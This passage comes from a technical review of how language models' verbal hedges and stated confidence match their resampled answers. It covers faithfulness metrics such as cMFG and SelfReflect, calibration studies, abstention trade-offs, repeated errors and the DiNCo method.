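which is 0.5 for c = 1 but 0.75 for c = 0.5. A speaker who draws its decisiveness evenly from the whole range gets about 0.67. So a model that added "it's fifty-fifty" to every answer would score 0.75, although its hedges would tell the user nothing. That is higher than the 0.5 to 0.7 that Yona and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on metacognition, give as typical of current models.

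A cMFG above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its confidence. It helps to also report the correlation between decisiveness and sampled confidence, as Liu and colleagues do in *MetaFaith*, because a model cannot raise this correlation by hedging everything equally.

Gani and colleagues point out that reasoning models' confidence scores often fall in a narrow range, which can also leave many bins with few replies or none. The result then depends on how the evaluator handles these bins. Suppose a perfectly faithful model always has a sampled confidence above 0.7, and the evaluator gives each of the seven empty bins a score of 0.5. The model's cMFG would be (3 × 1 + 7 × 0.5)/10 = 0.65.

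Their variant, cMFG*, chooses the bins so that each contains the same number of replies, then weights each bin by its width, so it averages only over the range of confidence that the model uses. This changes the baseline, because a model whose sampled confidence is spread between 0.7 and 1 can score about 0.85 without ever hedging. A cMFG* score is easiest to interpret next to the score the same answers would get if the model had stated them all without hedging.

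### Stated percentages

When the model states its confidence as a number, no judge is needed to rate how confident its wording sounds. If the model says it is 90% sure of 1961, the gap between its stated and sampled confidence is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, and the faithfulness is 0.75. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) also work with replies that give a percentage after each sentence. For these, they calculate the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within a fixed tolerance of the sampled confidence, and they use this share in training.

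Another approach compares the percentage with a single fresh reply, using squared error. Let q be the stated confidence and p the true probability that a fresh reply agrees with the claim. Let Y be 1 if the fresh reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is (q − Y)², which is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is therefore

$$\begin{aligned} E[(q-Y)^2] &= p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \\ &= q^2 - 2pq + p \\ &= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p) \end{aligned}$$

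The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on what the model states, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so the model minimises its expected loss by stating the true share. With p = 0.65, the expected loss is 0.0625 + 0.2275 = 0.29 for a stated confidence of 90% and 0.2275 for 65%. This loss is the Brier score, which forecasters use to compare a stated probability with what happened. Here the event is the model's own next answer.

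The square is needed because the absolute error |q − Y| would reward exaggeration. The expected loss would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or 0.65 − 0.30q in the example, which falls as q rises, so the model would do best by claiming to be 100% sure. Reporting 65% honestly would give an expected loss of 0.455, compared with 0.35 for claiming 100%. The faithfulness score also uses an absolute gap, but it avoids this problem because the evaluator estimates p from many replies before taking the difference.

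If the model states a whole distribution, such as 65% for 1961, 25% for 1962 and 10% for 1958, the evaluator can add up the squared errors for the three years. The same argument applies to each year separately, so stating the true shares is again the best policy.

One fresh reply is very weak evidence about one claim, but the average loss over thousands of questions can show which of two ways of stating confidence is more faithful. The average loss is less useful for comparing two models. The term p(1 − p) is near zero for a model that nearly always gives the same answer and as high as 0.25 for a model that is evenly split, so the first model may have a lower loss even if its stated confidence is less faithful.

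### The cost of sampling noise

Even a perfectly faithful speaker doesn't get a faithfulness of 1, because the evaluator has only an estimate of the share. Suppose the true share of 1961 is 0.65 and the model says it is 65% sure. With 20 replies, the average gap between the stated and observed shares is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi N}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.65 \times 0.35}{20\pi}} \approx 0.085$$

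so the speaker's expected score is about 0.915. With 100 replies the loss falls to 0.038. It also depends on the share, and there is no loss at all if the model always gives the same answer. Averaged over all levels of confidence, the loss with 20 replies is about 0.07, so a perfect speaker would have a cMFG of around 0.93.

The noise affects some speakers more than others. If the model states 1961 flatly, the gap is 1 minus the observed share. Errors in that share average out, so the expected score is still 0.65. Small samples therefore make good speakers look worse but don't change the expected score of the bluntest ones, which narrows the difference between them.

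The expected squared gap between q and a share estimated from N replies is (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/N. Subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1), where p̂ is the observed share, removes the second term on average. For the claim of 90%, the corrected squared error is 0.0625 − 0.0120 = 0.0505. The corrected value can be negative for a single question, but its average over many questions is unbiased.

These calculations assume that the replies are random draws, but *MetaFaith* takes its 20 comparison replies from beam search and weights them equally. Beam search never repeats a string, so the result is the fraction of the most likely wordings that agree with the claim. That may be far from the probability that a randomly drawn reply would agree.

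### Scoring a summary of the whole distribution

The faithfulness score tests only the claims a reply makes, not what it leaves out. "Probably 1961" scores well even if the reply doesn't mention that the model often answers 1962. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric called SelfReflect for replies that try to describe the full range of answers, such as "most likely 1961, but possibly 1962, with a small chance of 1958".

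Their idea is that a perfect summary tells a reader exactly as much about the model's next answer as the sampled answers themselves would. If A is the set of sampled answers, S the summary and B a new answer, this condition is

$$p(B \mid A) = p(B \mid S)$$

Comparing the probabilities of whole answers is impractical, so SelfReflect uses a fill-in-the-blank test. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the two distributions over whole answers match exactly when the predictions for every blanked-out word match. The test has four steps:

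1. Draw 50 answers from the model to serve as the reference set, then 50 fresh answers to serve as test material.
2. Remove one word from a fresh answer, giving for example "He was born in ___".
3. Have a judge model predict the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 reference answers.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and average over all the words, fresh answers and questions.

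The 1-Wasserstein distance between the judge's two predictions is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one into the other, of the probability moved times how far it moves. Lower scores are better. If the summary is just "1961", the judge puts nearly all its probability on that year, but after seeing the sampled answers it puts 65% on 1961 and 25% and 10% on two other years. If all different words are equally far apart, about 0.35 of the probability would have to move. A summary that gives all three years and their shares would bring the distance close to zero.

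In the actual metric, Kirchhof and colleagues flatten the judge's predictions so that synonyms of the missing word also get some probability. They skip common words such as "the" and use Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct as the judge. Scoring 1,000 questions takes 67 minutes on eight A100 GPUs.

They validated the metric in three ways. To test whether it could tell good summaries from worse ones, they sampled answers to 1,000 questions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write summaries of different quality. SelfReflect ranked a good summary above one with altered facts in 99.8% of cases, but most of the simpler methods also did so in over 90%. A harder test compared good summaries with almost-good ones, which contained nothing false but left out some possibilities and details. SelfReflect ranked the good summary higher in 94.2% of cases, whereas a language model asked to rate the summaries directly did so in only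 47.9%, no better than guessing.

SelfReflect was less reliable on relative frequencies. When one summary gave the most likely answer and then its alternatives in order, and the other listed them all with "or", SelfReflect ranked the first summary as better 74.4% of the time. This rose to 83.5% when the better summary gave percentages. In the birth-year example, this is the difference between telling a user "probably 1961, possibly 1962" and "1961 or 1962".

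Multiple-choice questions allowed a direct check, because the distance between the stated percentages and the model's true shares is easy to calculate. On single questions, SelfReflect's ranking of the summaries correlated with the correct ranking at 0.66, compared with 0.80 for the directly prompted judge. When scores were averaged over 1,000 questions, both ranked the types of summary perfectly. SelfReflect is therefore better suited to comparing methods than to judging a single reply.

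Finally, people compared pairs of summaries for 200 trivia questions. Five raters judged each pair while looking at ten sampled answers. Kirchhof and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.690 between SelfReflect and the majority of the raters, and 0.723 among the raters themselves. The comparison slightly favors SelfReflect, since a majority of five is less erratic than one person, but the directly prompted judge reached only 0.517 on the same test.

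The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline from the same model and questions. Even human-written summaries of answers from Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model in the same family, scored 0.090 rather than zero. The metric also ignores length. Kirchhof and colleagues note that a model could probably get an excellent score by pasting 50 sampled answers into its reply, and they recommend reporting the length of the summaries too.

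### Replies of "I don't know"

Yona and colleagues exclude non-answers from their scores. These made up 1% of replies under their standard prompt and 10% when they asked the model to hedge if it was uncertain. In *MetaFaith* the share was at most 5%.

Leaving refusals out can change a model's score considerably. For example, a model that never hedges and has a sampled confidence of 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.35 on the other half has an average faithfulness of 0.65. If it refuses all the questions in the uncertain half, its average rises to 0.95. That may be a real improvement, since the model no longer states uncertain answers as facts. But the model could also refuse questions on which its answers never vary, and the score would not count those refusals against it.

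An evaluator can test the refusals by asking the same questions again in fresh contexts and instructing the model to give its best guess. If the guesses are scattered, "I don't know" was accurate, because the model had no settled answer. If 19 out of 20 agree, it was misleading, at least as a description of the model's answers. But the added instruction changes the prompt, so the guesses come from a somewhat different distribution.

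SelfReflect can score a refusal without special treatment because it accepts any text as a summary. "I don't know" gives the judge no information about which year is missing. The judge's predictions will differ sharply from those based on the sampled answers if nearly all the answers are 1961, but only slightly if the answers are spread over 40 different years. The metric therefore treats "I don't know" as a statement that no answer stands out.

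### Longer answers and reasoning

The faithfulness formula allows for several claims, but Yona and colleagues tested it on short answers that usually contained one. In longer answers, a claim may have no counterpart in the other replies, so *MetaFaith* compares each claim with every full sampled reply. The judge decides whether the reply supports the claim, with "yes" counting as 1, "no" as 0 and "n/a" as a half.

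Omissions can change a claim's score a lot. Suppose a short biography states that a man studied in Leeds. Of 20 further replies, four also mention Leeds and 16 don't mention where he studied. None of them contradicts the claim, so its sampled confidence is 1 under the 2024 definition. If the judge marks the 16 replies "n/a", the confidence is (4 + 8)/20 = 0.60, because each "n/a" counts as half. If the judge marks them "no" because they don't support the claim, it falls to 0.20. A model may leave out a detail because it is unsure of it or because the detail is unimportant, and the replies alone don't show which.

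Averaging over claims can also hide a low score on the claim that matters to the user. If a biography contains nine facts that the model always repeats and an unhedged "born in 1961" that scores 0.65, its faithfulness is (9 × 1 + 0.65)/10 = 0.965. A user who only wanted the birth year couldn't see the problem from that average, so it helps to report the score of the least faithful claim as well.

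Long reasoning is harder still, because two attempts at the same problem may have no steps in common. Gani and colleagues therefore keep everything the model has written up to a given step and sample ten continuations from there. The sampled confidence of the original step is the share of continuations consistent with it. They do this for at most 20 steps per attempt, since sampling at every step would take too much compute.

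This differs from measuring the model's confidence in a fresh context. Once the earlier reasoning is fixed, the next step can be nearly certain even if a new attempt would lead to another answer, as in the cyclist problem. A step can therefore accurately express the model's confidence given its earlier reasoning, while the final answer sounds far more certain than repeated attempts would justify.

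Gani and colleagues also compared resampling with two other estimates of confidence, one based on token probabilities and one that combines them with the model's internal activations. On a set of very hard expert questions, the average confidence of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was 0.70 by resampling, 0.61 by token probabilities and 0.82 by the combined method. The average decisiveness of its reasoning was 0.55, so the model sounded less sure than it was by all three measures, with gaps ranging from 0.06 to 0.27.

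## Tests against questions with known answers

The faithfulness score compares a model's claims with its own resampled answers, so it needs no answer key. An evaluator who has the right answers can also check whether answers that a model gives 70% of the time are right 70% of the time. If so, resampling gives a user evidence about the world as well as about the model.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on a large scale. For each question they found the most common answer class, k*, and recorded its share of the replies and whether it was right. A model is calibrated in their sense if, for every share p,

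$$\Pr[\,k^* \text{ is right} \mid \pi(k^*) = p\,] = p$$

The birth-year question would contribute a wrong answer with a share of 0.65. The definition covers only the top answer, so a model can meet it even if answers with a 25% share, such as 1962, are not right a quarter of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration of the whole distribution too strong a property to expect in general.

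### Direct answers and reasoned answers

The tests covered base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets: GSM8K (school math word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition math problems), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for math only, after step-by-step reasoning. There were more than 650 evaluations, with up to 10,000 questions per set and 50 replies per question at temperature 1.

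| | Answers directly | Reasons first (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Well calibrated in nearly every test | Underconfident |
| Post-trained model | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school problems, overconfident on competition problems |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration didn't depend on size, and models with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest. A weak model can be well calibrated because its answers vary from sample to sample. If it is right on 10% of the questions in a set, good calibration requires its most common answer to each question to make up, on average, about 10% of the samples. Whether these models answered in a phrase or a sentence also made little difference to calibration.

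Using the most common answer's share of the replies as the measure of confidence biases it slightly upwards, because chance partly determines which answer is most common. With 50 replies, this matters mainly when several answers are nearly tied. A more serious limit is that the good result comes from a base model prompted with five worked examples, a setup few people use. Most people use products that run on post-trained models, many of which reason before they answer.

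### Why base models might be calibrated

Nobody trains base models to give their answers in the right proportions, but Nakkiran and colleagues derive an explanation for this result from the training objective. Pretraining minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next.

Suppose that on all the questions where a model's top answer has a share of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would improve the model. On these questions, multiply the probability of every string that expresses the top answer by 9/14, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The top answer's share falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the combined share of the others rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The average loss per question falls by

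$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.70} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.40}{0.30} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

If training had found this rule, the model would be calibrated on these questions. The argument that training finds such rules when they are easy to learn has three steps, and only the first is fully proven.

The first step is a theorem that, for any grouping rule, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this type lowers its loss. The size of the correction may depend on the top answer's share.

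The second step is to assume that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a proof of a weaker claim, that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, those corrections would do little to improve slightly larger networks trained to minimise the loss. The extension to real language models is a conjecture.

The third step concerns which corrections are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the correction over its token probabilities, starting with the first. Let g be the probability that the reply ends in the top answer if it continues with a given token. In the 70% example, the model must multiply that token's probability by

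$$1 - \tfrac{5}{14}\,g$$

and rescale. The token "1961" settles the answer, so g is 1 and the factor is 0.64. For "1962", g is 0 and the factor is 1. An opening such as "He" leaves g at 0.70, which gives a factor of 0.75. Other neutral openings get the same factor, so rescaling cancels it. To apply the correction, the model needs to know at each point how likely it is to end up at its own top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities from the original ones and the values of g. They don't prove that a model which could represent the correction would learn it.

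According to the argument, a model should be well calibrated when it can tell, before it writes the first token, how its answers would be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. This condition holds for direct answers to trivia questions but not for reasoned answers to hard mathematics problems.

To test the prediction, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. Each add-on had to give final answers in the same proportions as the model, but directly from the question, without reasoning. The models whose add-ons did this well were also the well-calibrated ones. But there were only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and most of the bad ones involved reasoning, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between direct and reasoned answers. The remaining bad case is more informative because it involved no reasoning.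 The smallest model was hard to predict and poorly calibrated when it answered in sentences.

The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail, for example, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

### The effect of post-training

The log loss penalises a model for giving an answer more often than that answer is right, but a reward for right answers does not. Suppose the evidence gives 1961 a 60% chance of being right and 1962 a 40% chance. A model that earns one point for each right answer does best by answering 1961 every time, so 1961 makes up 100% of its resampled answers but is right only 60% of the time.

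Three related 7-billion-parameter models show the effect. A Mistral base model was reasonably well calibrated, and so was the same model after further training on example conversations, which still uses the log loss. The third model had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Nakkiran and colleagues found it significantly miscalibrated. The theory allows for some reward-trained models to be calibrated, but gives no reason to expect it.

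Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In their first experiment, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D. They did not resample, but when a reply is a single letter, these probabilities are the shares that repeated sampling at temperature 1 would approach. They scored all four options, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues score only the top answer.

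Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but increased the expected calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the question in the chat format that these models normally use raised the error again, to 0.22. The total increase differed a lot between models. The error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues base the overconfidence in their title on a separate experiment, in which they showed each post-trained model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They placed the same answer either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. When it was in the model's turn, the probability of "True" was 0.16 higher on average, and stated percentages were 18 points higher. Since they tried each of the four options, many of these "own" answers were ones the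 model would not have chosen. The experiment shows that a model rates an answer as more likely to be right when it appears in the model's own turn, which is another reason to resample in a fresh context.

### The cost of abstaining

Even perfect calibration doesn't tell a user which answers are wrong. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, and the top answer's share is 0.95 on 500 of them, 0.65 on 300 and 0.40 on 200. It gets 475, 195 and 80 of these right, or 750 in total, and 250 wrong. If it declines to answer the last group, it avoids 120 errors but loses 80 right answers. If it also declines the middle group, only 25 errors remain, but it loses 275 right answers in all, or 37% of the total. A user can't use the shares to separate the 195 right answers in the middle group from the 105 wrong ones, because calibration guarantees only that 65% of the group is right.

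How much a model loses depends on discrimination, which is how well its right answers can be told apart from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for this in their 2026 paper on metacognition and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Savage and colleagues got at most 0.79 from GPT-4 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues got 0.68 to 0.72 from GPT-4o-mini on biographies. All these results come from older models.

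Yona and colleagues then used a simulation to show what such values mean in practice. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, with overlapping confidence scores modelled on the results of Nakkiran and colleagues. After they adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, the AUROC was 0.71. Reducing errors from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the right answers.

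| AUROC | Right answers lost when errors fall from 25% to 5% |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Under 5% |

The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declines the other 59%, so about 12% of the answers that users see are wrong. In the simulation, reducing that 12% to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers, although this estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the score distributions near a confidence of 1.

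Developers seem unwilling to have their models decline many more questions to reduce errors. Yona and colleagues plotted published results on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and found that most leading models declined few questions and made many errors, while the models with fewer errors declined much more often. The researchers conclude that a model should usually hedge its uncertain answers instead of withholding them.

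### Unanimous wrong answers

Resampling cannot expose an error that a model repeats every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) counted such errors in DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked each model 100 TriviaQA questions, then drew three more answers per question. DeepSeek made nine errors, four of which recurred in all three extra answers. Sonnet made eight, two of which recurred in all three.

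These counts are too small to give a rate. The 95% Wilson intervals run from about 19% to 73% for DeepSeek and from 7% to 59% for Sonnet. Three matching extra answers are also weak evidence that a model never varies, since an answer it gives 65% of the time would come up in all three 27% of the time. Meyer and colleagues sampled DeepSeek's extra answers at a temperature of 0.8, which probably made agreement more common than it would have been at 1.

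They also found that a faulty answer key can produce the same pattern. Automatic scoring had marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong, but on inspection four were right and one question had a disputed answer. If a model always repeats a right answer that the key marks wrong, the answer looks just like a confident error.

Larger studies confirm that the problem is common. *HACK* (2025) found that models gave 9% to 43% of their wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The measures included semantic entropy, and the finding held across a range of thresholds for "high" certainty. Models also gave many right answers with low certainty.

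*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but errors that repeated across samples stayed as common or became more so. Resampling can therefore catch a smaller fraction of larger models' errors. All four types of error detector in the study did much worse on the repeated errors. Different models often repeat different errors, and detection improved when the detector also used a second model's internal activations.

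A well-calibrated model can still have a high rate of confident error, because a small gap between share and accuracy is enough to produce one. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions unanimously and is right on 97% of those. Its confidence on them is only three points too high, but it has made 24 unanimous errors. If it gets half of the other 200 questions wrong, those 24 are 19% of all its errors.

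Rewording the question may expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that a model corrects when the question is reworded from those that recur under every wording. An evaluator who sends the same prompt 20 times can't tell the two apart, because the model may give the same wrong answer all 20 times in either case. In the first case, the answers agree partly because of how the prompt is worded.

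### Adding the model's own assessment

A model's assessment of an answer can also provide information that its repeated answers lack. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) combines the two in a method called DiNCo, which starts from the observation that a model will often accept whichever answer it sees. A model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% confidence to 1980 in one conversation and 60% to 1990 in another, though they can't both be right.

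DiNCo generates several alternatives to the answer, asks about each one separately, and divides the confidence in the original answer by the total. It then averages the result with s, the share of sampled answers that agree with the original:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{v_0}{\max(1,\; v_0 + \sum_i w_i v_i)}$$

Here v₀ is the model's confidence in the original answer, v_i is its confidence in alternative i, and w_i reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat each other or don't contradict the original. Suppose the model gives 1961 a confidence of 0.9, 1962 a confidence of 0.8 and 1958 a confidence of 0.3. Dividing 0.9 by the total, 2.0, gives 0.45. Averaging this with the sampled share of 0.65 gives 0.55.

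Wang and Stengel-Eskin sampled 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SimpleQA to test the method. They excluded 86 SimpleQA questions from all their experiments because Gemini returned errors on them. In most of the tests, v was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. DiNCo used five samples and five alternatives, while the method based on agreement alone used ten samples. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

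| Model and questions | Agreement alone | Self-assessment alone | DiNCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.835 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.826 | 0.864 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.750 | 0.644 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.748 | 0.617 | 0.762 |

DiNCo also had a lower calibration error than agreement alone in all six cases. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, agreement among even 100 samples was worse than DiNCo with ten calls, although it took 7.6 times as much computation. Extra samples measure more precisely how often the model gives each answer, but they can't make that frequency better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

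The gains were uneven. On SimpleQA, the probability of the exact answer string had a slightly higher AUROC than DiNCo for both models (0.800 and 0.773). On individual claims in biographies, DiNCo was better calibrated than agreement alone but separated true claims from false ones about equally well. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only written output, as an evaluator must if the provider hides token probabilities, DiNCo's AUROC on SimpleQA fell to 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.697 for Gemini, both below the values for agreement alone.

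Taking a simple average of agreement and the stated percentage may add little. When Meyer and colleagues did this, the AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet, but neither change was statistically reliable. Agreement alone did far worse than the stated percentages, scoring 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. This gap may reflect progress in newer models, but the comparison is very uncertain because it used only three extra samples per question and each model made only eight or nine errors.

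DiNCo can lower the score of a wrong answer that the model gives every time. A model that always answers 1961 has a sampled share of 1, but if it also accepts 1962 when asked, its DiNCo score falls well below 1. The score does not fall this way for a firm misconception, where the model rejects every alternative. Because the score mixes two kinds of evidence, it no longer estimates how often the model would give an answer. The DiNCo score of 0.55 for 1961 may better predict whether the answer is correct than the sampled share of 0.65, but an evaluator checking whether the model described its own answers correctly still needs the sampled share.

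## Tests of whether models' words match their sampled answers

In 2024, Yona and colleagues applied the faithfulness score to five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and Google's Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra. The questions came from PopQA, which covers people, places and works that are often obscure, and from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. Each model answered every question once, taking the most probable token at each step, and then gave 20 more answers for comparison. All five models are now obsolete, but later studies reuse this design.

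When the prompt only asked for a full answer in at most one sentence, the models never hedged, even though the highest average sampled confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8. Their cMFG, a score that gives every level of confidence equal weight, was between 0.52 and 0.57. A model that always sounds certain would score about 0.5. The small excess can't come from hedging and probably reflects where the confidence scores fell within the bins, so differences of a few hundredths in cMFG mean little.

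Yona and colleagues then tried three more instructions. Telling the models to give less detail when unsure had no effect. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but only to 0.59 on Natural Questions, and no other model scored above 0.58 with this instruction. Adding worked examples, chosen to suit what each model was sure and unsure of, raised GPT-4's score on PopQA to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53.

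Even 0.70 is below the 0.75 that a speaker would get by calling every answer fifty-fifty. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against sampled confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, and found a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and stated others without hedging even though their other samples often contradicted those answers.

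Yona and colleagues give almost the same range, 0.5 to 0.7, for current models in their 2026 paper on metacognition. They report no new measurement, so the range is weak evidence about the newest models.

### Prompts that ask for hedging

*MetaFaith* (Liu et al.) tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and unanswerable questions. When the models were not asked to hedge, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

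Liu and colleagues interpret scores below 0.5 as worse than choosing a level of decisiveness at random, but an uneven spread of replies across confidence levels could also produce them. If replies cover every level of confidence evenly, a model that ignores its own confidence scores at least 0.5 whatever it says. A score of 0.36 therefore means either that the model sounded surer when it was less sure, or that some confidence bins held few replies or none. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a hallucination-detection dataset, with every prompt, which suggests a problem with the scoring. Taken literally, this score would mean that the model sounded completely certain of answers that all its comparison replies contradicted, or completely uncertain of answers that none of them contradicted.

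Liu and colleagues next tried adding one of four short requests to express uncertainty. With the best request for each model and dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. No request was best for every model, and larger models in a family did only slightly better. For 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness had no statistically reliable correlation with average sampled confidence across datasets, so most models did not consistently hedge more on the datasets where their answers varied more.

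Twelve more elaborate prompts helped a little. They included step-by-step instructions, worked examples, and the promise of a reward for matching words to confidence. The best raised a model's average by up to 0.08, but no prompt worked for every model and dataset.

Liu and colleagues also tried methods meant to make confidence match the facts. One of these, Fact-and-Reflection, has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before answering. It lowered four models' scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. These scores are again lower than a speaker with no self-knowledge should get, so the size of the drop is doubtful, but there is no sign that the method helped.

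*MetaFaith* is named after a technique in which another model writes the instructions. For each of three strategies, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each write ten system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede the user's question. In one strategy, the model is told to write notes reflecting on its confidence before it answers. In another, it is described as an agent with high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a good sense of its own uncertainty. The most successful strategy combines this description with examples of hedging phrases.

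These combined prompts raised the average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with not asking the model to hedge, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to hedge, with little loss of accuracy. People preferred the MetaFaith replies to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the combined prompt separately on PopQA. The table gives the cMFG with the prompts that GPT-4o wrote.

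| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They conclude that the description of metacognitive sensitivity is crucial, but the hedging examples alone produced 46% to 84% of the full gain. For Llama, the description alone did as well as both together. Each part may work mainly by making the model hedge more.

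The best score in the table also only equals the 0.75 that the fifty-fifty speaker gets. A model could therefore achieve much of this gain by moving all its wording towards the middle of the scale, without getting better at telling its firm answers from its shaky ones. The cMFG scores can't rule this out, and an experiment by Liu and Cohan gives some reason to suspect it.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

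Liu and Cohan interpret each hedge as the model's average sampled confidence when it uses that hedge. To find out how stable these averages are, they tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. They counted only hedges that a model used at least ten times, and treated the absence of a hedge as another expression with its own average.

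Within a dataset, these averages carried over fairly well to new questions. A hedge's average typically differed from the model's actual confidence in a new sentence by 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one dataset to another, the gap grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So if GPT-5's "probably" goes with an average confidence of 0.80 on one set of questions, its actual confidence when it uses the word on another set might easily be 0.54.

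A model can have a small gap even if its hedges all mean nearly the same thing, so a small gap isn't necessarily a good sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gaps, 0.08 within a dataset and 0.12 across datasets, but its hedges differed very little from each other. Liu and Cohan measure this difference with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the hedges' averages divided by their mean. It was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so if its hedges averaged 0.80, they would typically be within about 0.06 of that. The highest coefficient for any model was 0.29.

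Liu and Cohan argue that the models had different levels of confidence to express, since their sampled confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1. But a range can be that wide even if nearly all the values are close to 1. It would help to know how far off a reader would be if they ignored the hedges and always guessed the model's average confidence, but none of the study's seven measures includes this comparison.

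The order of the hedges seemed more stable across datasets than their values. If "probably" went with higher confidence than "possibly" on one dataset, it usually did on the others, and the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell sharply for most models. The table gives the results for five of the models.

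| Model | Gap, same dataset | Gap, other datasets | Variation between hedges | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
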